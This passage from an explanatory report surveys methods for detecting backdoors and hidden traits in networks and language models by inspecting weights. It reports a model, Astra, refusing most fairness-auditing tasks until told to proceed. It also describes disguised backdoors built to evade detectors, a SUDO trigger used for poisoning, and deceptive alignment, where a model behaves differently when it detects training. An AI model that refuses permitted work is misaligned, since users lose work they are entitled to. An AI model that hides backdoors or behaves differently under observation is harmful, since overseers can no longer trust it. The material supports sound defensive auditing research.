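The researchers then asked 13 of the questions about 50 clean and 50 backdoored transformers. For each question, they scored how much more likely the reader was to give a suspicious answer than a normal one, then averaged the scores. When the trigger was always the first token, the AUROC was 0.93. At the chosen threshold, the reader flagged 94% of the backdoored models and 20% of the clean ones.

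That false positive rate would be a serious problem in routine screening. If 100 of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the reader would flag 94 of them along with 1,980 clean models, so only about one in 22 flagged models would have a backdoor.

In a second test that mixed four kinds of attack, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The attacks included weaker backdoors, which were trained with much less emphasis on the trigger, and disguised ones, for which the attacker also trained the model to keep the detectors' statistics close to those of clean models. The table compares the reader with detectors that use the overall size of the weights or a combined statistic on the value and output matrices.

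| Attack | Overall size | Value and output statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger is the first token | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same trigger, disguised | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger is the last token | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Same as the first, but weaker | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The value and output statistic is good at detecting a trigger in the first position, because attention has to carry the information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A trigger already in the last position largely bypasses attention, so the statistic does little better than guessing. The Weight Oracle is less affected by the trigger's position, and its score never falls below 0.74.

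The individual figures are uncertain because the test had only 50 backdoored models spread over four attacks, or about 12 per attack. In the earlier test with first-token triggers alone, the same statistic scored 0.752, well below the 0.927 in the table, so it is unclear from these experiments which detector is better on that attack. The Weight Oracle's advantage on the last two attacks is larger, but it also needs to be confirmed on more models.

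### Why the oracle detects correlates

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. For one backdoored model, for example, it reported large value and output matrices, a strong attention pathway and a shortcut for some input, but it did not identify the trigger or the class that the trigger produces. One backdoor that had barely changed the weights went undetected. That model's score was −56.5, slightly more normal than the −55.5 of a typical clean model.

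Learning to simulate transformers didn't help the oracle overall. An oracle initialized from parts of the simulator had an AUROC of 0.73 on the mixed attacks, compared with 0.81 for one trained from scratch. Its AUROC improved to 0.974 on first-token triggers but fell to 0.566 on last-token triggers and 0.496 on the weaker backdoors. If the oracle's answers depended on following the target's computation, practice at simulation should have helped more widely.

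The researchers also haven't compared the oracle with a smaller detector trained on the same harmless faults. A linear probe on the oracle's early layers reached an AUROC of 0.88, which means much of the signal is easy to extract before the language model does most of its processing. A simple classifier might perform almost as well, although it couldn't answer questions in words.

Size is an even greater obstacle. GPT-3 has 110,592 rows in the attention and MLP matrices of each of its 96 layers, so one token per row would require about 10.6 million tokens. Each row also holds thousands of numbers instead of 8 or 16. Kabra and colleagues expect the computation to become impractical beyond a few million weights, and they have not tested whether compressing the weights would preserve the signs of a backdoor.

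## Can a general-purpose AI model read weights without special training?

LoRAcles and Weight Oracles learn to read weights by training on thousands of example networks. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model OpenAI released two months earlier, can read weights without this training. Given the weights of small networks, Astra named the task each one had learned. It also wrote working networks from scratch and repaired faulty ones. Takehi and colleagues call this weight-space programming and suggest that AI agents could use it to find hidden problems in a model without running it.

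### Which experiments used only the weights?

The experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access, as Honnibal (2026) pointed out the next day in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*. Only the first three experiments in the table rely on raw weights alone, and none of those three involves a language model.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
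|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape a network draws | About 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 171,664 | Raw weights | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language a small transformer learned | 7.2 million | Python code | 3 of 3 correct |
| Pick the flatterer from two copies of a language model | 270 million | Weights, then attention patterns as well | Failed with weights alone, then succeeded |
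| Improve Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B at maths | About 800 million | Python code and the model's answers | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The flattery test is the test most similar to a search for a hidden trait. Astra succeeded at it only when it could inspect attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights.

The Qwen result attracted the most attention, but Astra didn't discover the model's looping by reading its weights. Qwen's documentation warns about it, and the prompt mentioned it as a possible problem. According to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), 93% of Qwen's answers on the maths test ran until they hit the length limit. Astra's edit reduced this to 33.1%. It gave no significant gain in a version of Google's Gemma that rarely looped.

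Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, worked out how the edit works. Astra first read some of Qwen's answers and confirmed that they looped. It then wrote short texts with and without repetition, used them to construct a direction u that isolates looping, and built it into the output matrices of some MLP layers. For incoming activations a, such an edit adds (v·a)u to a layer's output, where v determines how much of u is added. The edit therefore writes a known technique, activation steering, into the weights.

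### Where the game is in the weights

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating and extending these experiments. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they showed Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of the four game-playing networks, three times each. Each model named the right game all 12 times. With the three shape-drawing networks, Astra was right 9 times out of 9 and Opus 8 out of 9.

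The researchers then shuffled the numbers within each matrix. Shuffling doesn't change a matrix's norm or the kurtosis of its weights, but it breaks the link between each number and its position. Both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their correct answers had depended on where the numbers were. Other models' answers show why this control is necessary. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

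Most of the positions that matter are in the first layer. Each game is played on a 10 × 10 grid, and the network receives five labelled copies of it, which mark things such as the player, moving objects and obstacles. The first layer connects these 500 inputs to 32 neurons, so it holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, or 93%.

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to calculate the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input. Heatmaps of the results show the maze in Pac-Man and, in Breakout, the paddle as a line along the bottom. These patterns appear because training changes a weight only when its input is active, so the weights for a cell where nothing ever appears stay close to their small starting values.

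Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they designed to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. In the first, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. The second is a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks between nine holes and hits a mole by choosing to do nothing. In the third, the player can't leave the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots.

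Astra recovered the layout every time. It named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, and in a less-trained network that used only six of the nine holes, it found exactly those six. But it mostly missed the mechanics. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, never noticed that the spaceship was firing, and called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. It got a mechanic right in only one run, on the third game, where it reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire shots because they had strong weights and the player never left its row. It gave this answer 64% confidence.

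A backdoor is more like the mechanics than the layout, because it is a rule for what the model does in a particular situation.

### Reading or remembering?

A model that recognizes a type of network can fill in details about it from memory. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tests this with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Opus received the weights as text, without names for the ten outputs, and had no tools.

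One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of small images with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. Its last layer treated the two groups differently. Opus found this split and identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence. The experimenter then renumbered the outputs, moving the vehicles to positions normally occupied by animals without changing the classifier's accuracy. Opus found the vehicle group in its new position but still labelled the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

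Opus made a similar mistake with a satellite photo classifier that was 99.57% accurate. It correctly linked a dark-green feature to one output, but called that output "frog" when the output stood for trees.

Opus could nevertheless do accurate arithmetic on individual weights. It worked out that one classifier had received only about three training updates, partly because stored averages that keep 90% of their old value at each update had fallen from 1 to about 0.9³ = 0.73. Most of these results come from single runs, and Opus had no calculator. The results suggest that Opus can find a real pattern in the weights but misinterpret it, which would be a particular problem with traits unlike any described in its training data.

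### Can Astra pick out a poisoned language model?

Takehi and colleagues proposed auditing as an application but didn't test whether Astra could find a backdoor. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million weights. Astra could open the weight files of two models but couldn't run code. The researchers told it that one of the two was poisoned and asked which.

The poison made a model produce gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The researchers mixed it in throughout one model's training and added it only at the end of another's. In further tests, they gave Astra pairs of LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5 0.8B. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller auditor with public weights.

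| Which one is bad? | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B | Chance of Astra's score or better by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | At chance | 73% |

The 17% in the second row is the chance of getting at least seven of ten answers right by guessing between two options (176 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes). A score of 7 of 10 is therefore weak evidence that Astra could detect the later poisoning.

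The 1% figure for malicious personas is less impressive than it looks, because it was calculated as if the 32 trials were independent. The trials reused the same four pairs of one harmless and one malicious adapter, drawn from only four adapters. Of the two harmless adapters, one explained things as if to a child and the other was gloomy and reluctant to help. Of the two malicious ones, one always lied and the other ran a scam.

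If Astra ranked the adapters by some property unrelated to malice, the two malicious adapters could occupy any two of the four places, giving six equally likely arrangements. Two of the six would correctly identify the malicious adapter in at least three of the four pairs, so a score of about 75% or higher could arise by luck a third of the time. Astra did rely on general differences, such as the harmless adapters tending to be largest in the later attention layers.

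Even the perfect score came from a misleading clue. A language model's embedding matrix has one row for each token, so a given row represents the same token in any two models with the same vocabulary. Astra found that the rows for a few reserved tokens, which almost never occur in normal text, had changed during training in the poisoned model but appeared unchanged in the clean one. It identified these tokens as the trigger. However, the gibberish response consisted of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, including the reserved ones, so the response probably caused the changes. An attacker who used only common words in the response might leave no such clue.

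For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and concluded that the model had learned to stop early, which was also wrong. The clean and poisoned versions were much harder to tell apart in this test because one was a slightly altered copy of the other.

Astra never identified a trigger or described a malicious behaviour in any of these tests. It was also told each time that one of the two options was bad, so the results don't give a false positive rate for an audit of a single model that may be clean.

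Access to code may help. Fatih Bulut described comparable audits by AI agents on 5 and 10 November, but Goworek and colleagues note that these either examined much smaller networks or used Python. These audits don't show that an agent can audit a language model by reading its weights unaided.

### Why a network that Astra wrote is easier to read

Goworek and colleagues did obtain an exact account of one network's behaviour, but Astra had written that network. They had given Astra the source code of Breakout and no tools, and asked it for a network that plays the game. They then asked Opus 5.5 and a separate Astra agent to each translate the finished weights into a Python program. The agents could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network.

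Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The agents also agreed on how the network works. It ignores the bricks and uses two neurons to track the ball's direction and four to predict the column where it will land. The second layer then moves the paddle to that column.

This worked because Astra had designed a set of rules and converted them into weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and the large ones make neurons act as on/off switches, which are easy to translate into "if" statements. Nothing in ordinary training keeps each rule in its own few neurons, and a network trained that way on the game has almost no zero weights and a typical weight of about 0.08.

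Astra also writes poor networks when a task has no simple rules. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%. The Breakout translation is therefore good evidence that these models can read a program stored as weights, but it is little evidence about whether they can detect backdoors that an attacker has trained into a model.

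### Does access to the weights help?

Researchers have also tested general-purpose models on medical decision networks, because they can define exactly what a correct network should do. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to apply four rules for deciding which radiotherapy plans need a physicist's attention. They planted flaws through the training data, then gave Opus 5.5 the rules and the weights, but no tools.

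Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. In some, training had effectively hidden one rule because that rule only ever applied together with another. In others, the safety threshold for the spinal cord was wrong by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. Opus found all 15 flaws of these two kinds and fixed each by changing a few weights. It also fixed the one backdoor it found.

Simple statistics found the same 15 flaws. If a network ignores a rule, the weights on that rule's inputs are small. An auditor can find a shifted threshold by calculating the dose at which a neuron switches on. In these networks, that dose is −10b/w, where b is the neuron's bias and w is its weight. With b = −0.54 and w = 2, the neuron switches on at 2.7 gray, when it should switch on near zero. These checks worked partly because Nusrat and Nusrat chose them knowing which flaws to look for, whereas Opus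 had to decide what to check.

The remaining three networks had a backdoor that made them approve certain faulty plans when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Opus found the backdoor in one of these networks, and the simple statistics revealed it in none.

Opus was also poor at recognizing networks without flaws. Of five such networks, it said two had no flaw without being pressed for an answer, and said so only tentatively about a third. It never reached a conclusion about the fourth. In the fifth, it reported a nonexistent flaw and proposed a repair that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

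Opus was faster when it tested the networks' behavior without access to their weights. With at most 150 test cases, it found every hidden rule and shifted threshold it was tested on, in two to three minutes each. It again found one of the three backdoors, but in a different network than before.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of being able to run calculations. They trained networks to predict deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage from simulated patient records. Some networks had learned a planted relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra had the weights alone, the weights and Python, or Python and the network's predictions without the weights. The table shows how often Astra recovered the relationship. The weights-only results use the standard instructions,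 and the results with Python use more explicit ones.

| What Astra could use | 353 weights | 3,457 weights | 38,401 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 12 of 12 | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Weights and calculator | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Predictions and calculator | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without the calculator, Astra couldn't work out the larger networks' predictions across the full range of patients. It calculated how the risk changed around one typical patient and assumed the same pattern held for all patients. With the calculator, it was reliable for networks of every size, and seeing the weights made no measurable difference.

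Astra's reading of small networks didn't depend on how the neurons were arranged. Liu and Yang reordered the neurons in two of the networks and reversed the signs of half the neurons, which changed the weights but not the predictions. Astra found the same relationships with almost the same strengths. The shuffling test, by contrast, kept the values of the weights but destroyed the network's function.

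The wording of the instructions also affected whether Astra attempted a task. When Liu and Yang asked it to find or repair an unfair prediction for some group of patients, it declined 17 of 21 times, usually arguing that the question had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined 0 of 24 times. An auditor who counted the refusals as failures would have underestimated what Astra could do.

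These networks had at most 20 inputs, and their planted relationships affected predictions for many ordinary patients, so Astra could find the relationships without the weights by trying different inputs. None of the networks had a backdoor, so the experiments don't show whether Astra would need the weights to find a trait that appears only after a rare trigger.

### A capable researcher, or a new ability?

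In a post cited by Goworek and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research" and saw nothing spooky in the results. One experiment by Takehi and colleagues fits his view well. To find the attention heads that copy earlier text in a small transformer, Astra multiplied the weight matrices together. The prompt didn't mention this method, but Elhage and colleagues had already published it.

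Other critics accept that Astra did something useful but question whether the experiments fully support the broader claims. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs but notes that some findings rest on three or four correct answers about toy problems. Goworek and colleagues cite a critique that Qwen's gain in maths shrinks sharply when the model uses different settings for choosing each next word.

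It is also unclear whether Astra learned to read weights without any special training. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's later training stages included similar research tasks, but they have no direct evidence. Astra splits text into tokens the same way as two earlier OpenAI models that were much worse at writing weights, which suggests the improvement came from further training rather than a new base model.

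If Nanda is right, Astra's audits have much the same limits as the interpretability methods it uses. Astra could still save researchers a lot of time, because existing tools produce millions of features and word lists that nobody has time to read. Goworek and colleagues suggest that agents could take over much of this repetitive inspection even if they are no better at it than people.

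## Could inspecting weights ever prove that nothing is hidden?

An auditor who finds nothing in a model's weights, with or without an AI agent's help, hasn't shown that nothing is there. A proof would have to cover every input. The weights determine whether any input produces a given, precisely defined bad output, but trying every input would take far too long, as the count of five-token triggers showed. A practical proof therefore depends on whether some computation on the weights can give the answer in a reasonable time.

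The auditor also has to define which outputs count as bad, since no program can check for "nothing hidden". Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a definition for buggy code. A second language model reads the code, and the code counts as buggy if that model's answer ends in "YES". Any guarantee would then be only as reliable as the second model's judgment.

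### Why checking every input is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks made of ReLUs, units that output max(0, x). They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies a given set of limits on the network's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor might ask whether the output can reach at least 5 when every input is between 0 and 1. Checking a proposed input is easy, because the auditor can run the network on it. But a method that quickly answered such questions for every network would also quickly solve a huge range of other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

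The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each listing three conditions of which at least one must hold. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the network can check a clause by computing

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This gives 0 if all three conditions are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results. With 100 clauses, the output can reach 100 only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who can tell whether the output ever reaches 100 can tell whether the puzzle is solvable.

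The theorem is about the hardest networks, and those that ordinary training produces might have structure that makes them easier to check. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once we fix the state of every ReLU, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Yet Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, proved several properties of networks of this size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. One was that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then tries to repair the mismatch. It considers the on and off cases separately only if the repairs keep failing, and many ReLUs never needed separate cases.

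Those networks had five inputs. Researchers have since extended verification to other designs, including convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). But they still typically test it on classifiers for handwritten digits or small photographs, and often check only whether slight changes to one image can change its label, which proves nothing about other images. Nobody has come close to a proof covering every prompt for a language model with billions of weights.

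### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender the easier task of deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor, as a monitor would while the model runs. The functions in their game return yes or no, and all come from an agreed class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

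1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with x*.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can run it on random inputs. It wins if it accepts the clean pair or rejects the backdoored one, so guessing at random wins half the time.

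The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions. Suppose every function in F returns yes for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an f that returns yes for x* and an f* that returns yes for some other random input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would almost always see a function that returns yes for one random input and no for the input in question, and could do no better than guess.

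A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is small enough. It runs the function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. A backdoor affects so few inputs that the random ones probably miss it, so the new function should give the clean output. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote.

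How small ε must be depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of how varied its functions are. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "yes if x is at least t", it is 1, because no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best chance of winning falls short of 1 by roughly a constant times ε times the VC dimension, and is never less than one half.

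For example, if the VC dimension is 100 and a backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can draw about 200,000 examples per vote with at most a 20% chance of including an affected input. With enough votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 99.85% of the time. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game, because the defender can learn from more examples without drawing an affected input.

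This strategy can take exponential time, but if a fast algorithm can learn F from random examples, the defender can use it to make the whole defence fast. A fast defence doesn't require F to be learnable, however. In a class of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose and defence is trivial, even though the functions are too irregular to learn.

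Decision trees have a defence that is faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k tests to reach is reached by a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there were too many.

Suppose f has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The probability that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. The paths for the trigger in f and f* must together contain at least 60 questions, because otherwise the two trees would disagree on too many inputs. The clean tree almost certainly uses fewer than 30 of them, so the backdoored tree uses more than 30 and the defender catches it.

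Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They would like similar defences for other functions, but simple versions can fail. For example, each step in a logic formula can look ordinary on the trigger even though that combination of steps almost never occurs.

Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can reliably win when F includes every program of moderate size. They cite an earlier proof that some backdoors are infeasible to detect even by inspecting the whole model.

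### What if nobody hid the trait?

These impossibility results assume an attacker who designs the function to resist inspection. Ordinary training isn't designed to do this, and Christiano and colleagues think it is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic example by accident. The results therefore leave open whether a reliable method for finding accidental traits exists. Even without an attacker, a trained network can be very hard to understand.

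The positive results don't carry over directly to deceptive alignment, which is the main interest of Christiano and colleagues. This is the possibility that a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to behave differently otherwise. The trigger then arises from the model's design and training data rather than being chosen at random, so a defender who learns a new function from the model's answers might reproduce the same trait. A mechanistic defence looks more promising, since the computation that recognizes training could still be visible. The developer also has the training data and training records, which might reveal a trigger that is hard to find in the weights.

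### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton try to estimate the probability that a model produces a certain output on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, instead of proving that the output is impossible. Random sampling works for common outputs. But if an output never appears in 65,536 samples, we can't tell from the samples whether its probability is, say, 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

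Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was the model predicting a particular token as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. The methods had a budget of about 65,536 runs.

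Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws promising inputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose only one input produces the output token, and its probability is 10⁻⁸. If the method draws that input 1% of the time, it counts each draw as 10⁻⁸/10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ of a case. The average over all draws is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, the correct probability. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, and the other (Metropolis–Hastings) changes one token at a time, taking the rest of the input into account. Both have to find an input that produces the output token.

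Quadratic logit decomposition can estimate a token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real activations give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

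The table gives each method's average error, where lower is better. Underestimates count more than overestimates, so a tenfold underestimate scores 6.70, compared with 1.40 for a tenfold overestimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
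| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its lowest average error is about the same as overestimating every probability tenfold. It also needs a working example, which would be a serious weakness if the trigger were well hidden. Wu and Hilton compare this situation to a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

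Quadratic logit decomposition relies on a similar assumption, that the two parts of the activations are independent. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, it improved but stayed worse than importance sampling, so the assumption was causing errors. If a trigger produces activations unlike any combination of ordinary ones, the method could miss it. The tests also only covered probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, which is far above the chance of hitting a specific five-token trigger at random.

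Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition in two of three similar small transformers and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor worried about a catastrophic output might prefer those higher estimates, even though they would cause more false alarms.

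Wu and Hilton's organization, the Alignment Research Center, has since aimed to estimate a network's average output more efficiently than sampling can. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. Their joint probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the joint probability by sampling directly takes about 10¹⁸.

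The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time. This explanation would be at most a constant factor longer than the weights, but it might make no sense to a person. A follow-up paper from the center, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports estimates that clearly beat sampling without running the network on any particular input. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, so they had no learned traits to find. The center expects trained networks to be much harder.

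### Who controls the weights?

In one version of the center's plan, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training by following each change to the weights. This might double the cost of training. It would suit a developer auditing its own training run, which also has the data and earlier versions of the model and can check a suspicion by changing the data and training again. Such a developer is mainly concerned about accidental traits and poisoned data, and someone who slips in a few poisoned documents doesn't control the rest of the training.

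A buyer who receives weights from a stranger has a harder task, because the supplier can prepare for the audit. Even if the supplier provides training records, the buyer may have no way to confirm that the records match the weights. Test results are also less reassuring, because detectors based on weight statistics did worse on kinds of attack they weren't trained on.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model is in the developer's position for the fine-tuning and the buyer's for the base model.

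## Why is weight inspection not yet a routine check before release?

Developers use safety tests even though most of them prove nothing for certain. An imperfect inspection of a model's weights could also be useful if it worked on every model the developer might release, had a known error rate, finished before the release date, and produced a finding that someone could act on, such as a trigger to test or a batch of training data to remove. None of the weight-based methods described so far meets all four conditions.

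### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a hidden trait serious enough to stop its release. If p is the share of bad models, H is the detector's hit rate and F is its false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The Weight Oracle that Kabra and colleagues trained flagged 94% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones. If 100 out of 100,000 models were backdoored, a detector with these rates would flag 94 of them and 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 213 false alarms for each true one. The table shows what happens if the false positive rate falls and the hit rate stays at 94%.

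| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 94 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 94 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the hit rate would hardly reduce the share of false alarms. If the detector caught all 100 bad models but still flagged 20% of the clean ones, 99.5% of its alarms would be false. A site that screened the 3,000 or so adapted versions of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face would get about 600 false alarms while looking for three bad models. Kabra and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as high for deployment.

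One in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows how common serious hidden traits are. If one in ten models had such a trait, 34% of the alarms would be correct even with a 20% false positive rate.

Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate also takes many clean models. If a detector flags none of n clean models, we can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Kabra and colleagues found a high rate using 50 clean models, but even if none had been flagged, they could have shown only that the rate was below about 6%. The clean models also have to resemble the ones the developer wants to check, and no developer of frontier models has 3,000 finished models of its own.

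A developer with one candidate model might care more about what a pass means. With the original figures, an alarm raises the chance that the model is bad from 0.1% to 0.5%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.008%. The detector would therefore be more useful for reassurance than for identifying a bad model. But this reassurance depends on the 94% hit rate, which comes from tests of one kind of backdoor in very small networks. Every trigger in those tests was a single token, and the detector could have a much lower hit rate for traits with more complicated triggers.

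False alarms take less time to investigate when the finding is easy to test. Someone may have to spend days investigating an alarm that consists only of a high score. If the detector identifies a possible trigger, a tester can add it to some prompts and see within minutes whether the model's behaviour changes. A detector that identifies possible triggers could therefore be practical at a false positive rate that would make a score alone useless.

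### How close the methods come

The table compares some of the methods from earlier sections. WeightWatch's false positive rate is a share of conversations, whereas the other rates are shares of models or adapters.

| Method | What an auditor needs first | Evidence on false alarms | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on adapters | Labelled clean and backdoored adapters for the same base model | Flagged 1 of 50 clean adapters | A score |
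| WeightWatch | The base model and many ordinary conversations | Flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations | An unusual input, once someone has sent it |
| Introspection adapters | Hundreds of fine-tunes with known behaviours | High rate, not measured | A behaviour |
| LoRAcles | Up to 100,000 adapters for the same base model | Prone to hallucination | The subject of the fine-tuning, sometimes a trigger |
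| Weight Oracles | Thousands of small example networks | Flagged 20% of clean models | Signs of a fault |

Even with its low false positive rate, WeightWatch would produce many false alarms in use. If it flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations, a service with a million such conversations a day would get 5,000 false alarms.

For simple statistics, interpreting the results is a bigger obstacle than computing them, even for large models, because knowing what a normal result looks like requires clean models of the same kind for comparison. GPT-3 has six attention and MLP matrices in each of its 96 layers, or 576 in total. A singular value decomposition of one of the square ones takes tens of trillions of operations, which a modern AI processor can finish in seconds or minutes.

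### A scanner for open-weight models

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from February 2026, comes closer to a production check. It looks for backdoors in open-weight models by running them, so it isn't strictly weight inspection. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training text.

The scanner first has the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce some of the poisoned training examples. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and ranks them by their effects on the model's output probabilities and attention patterns, which gives the auditor a list of possible triggers to test. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner works without further training or advance knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's response.

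The scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that its false positive rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

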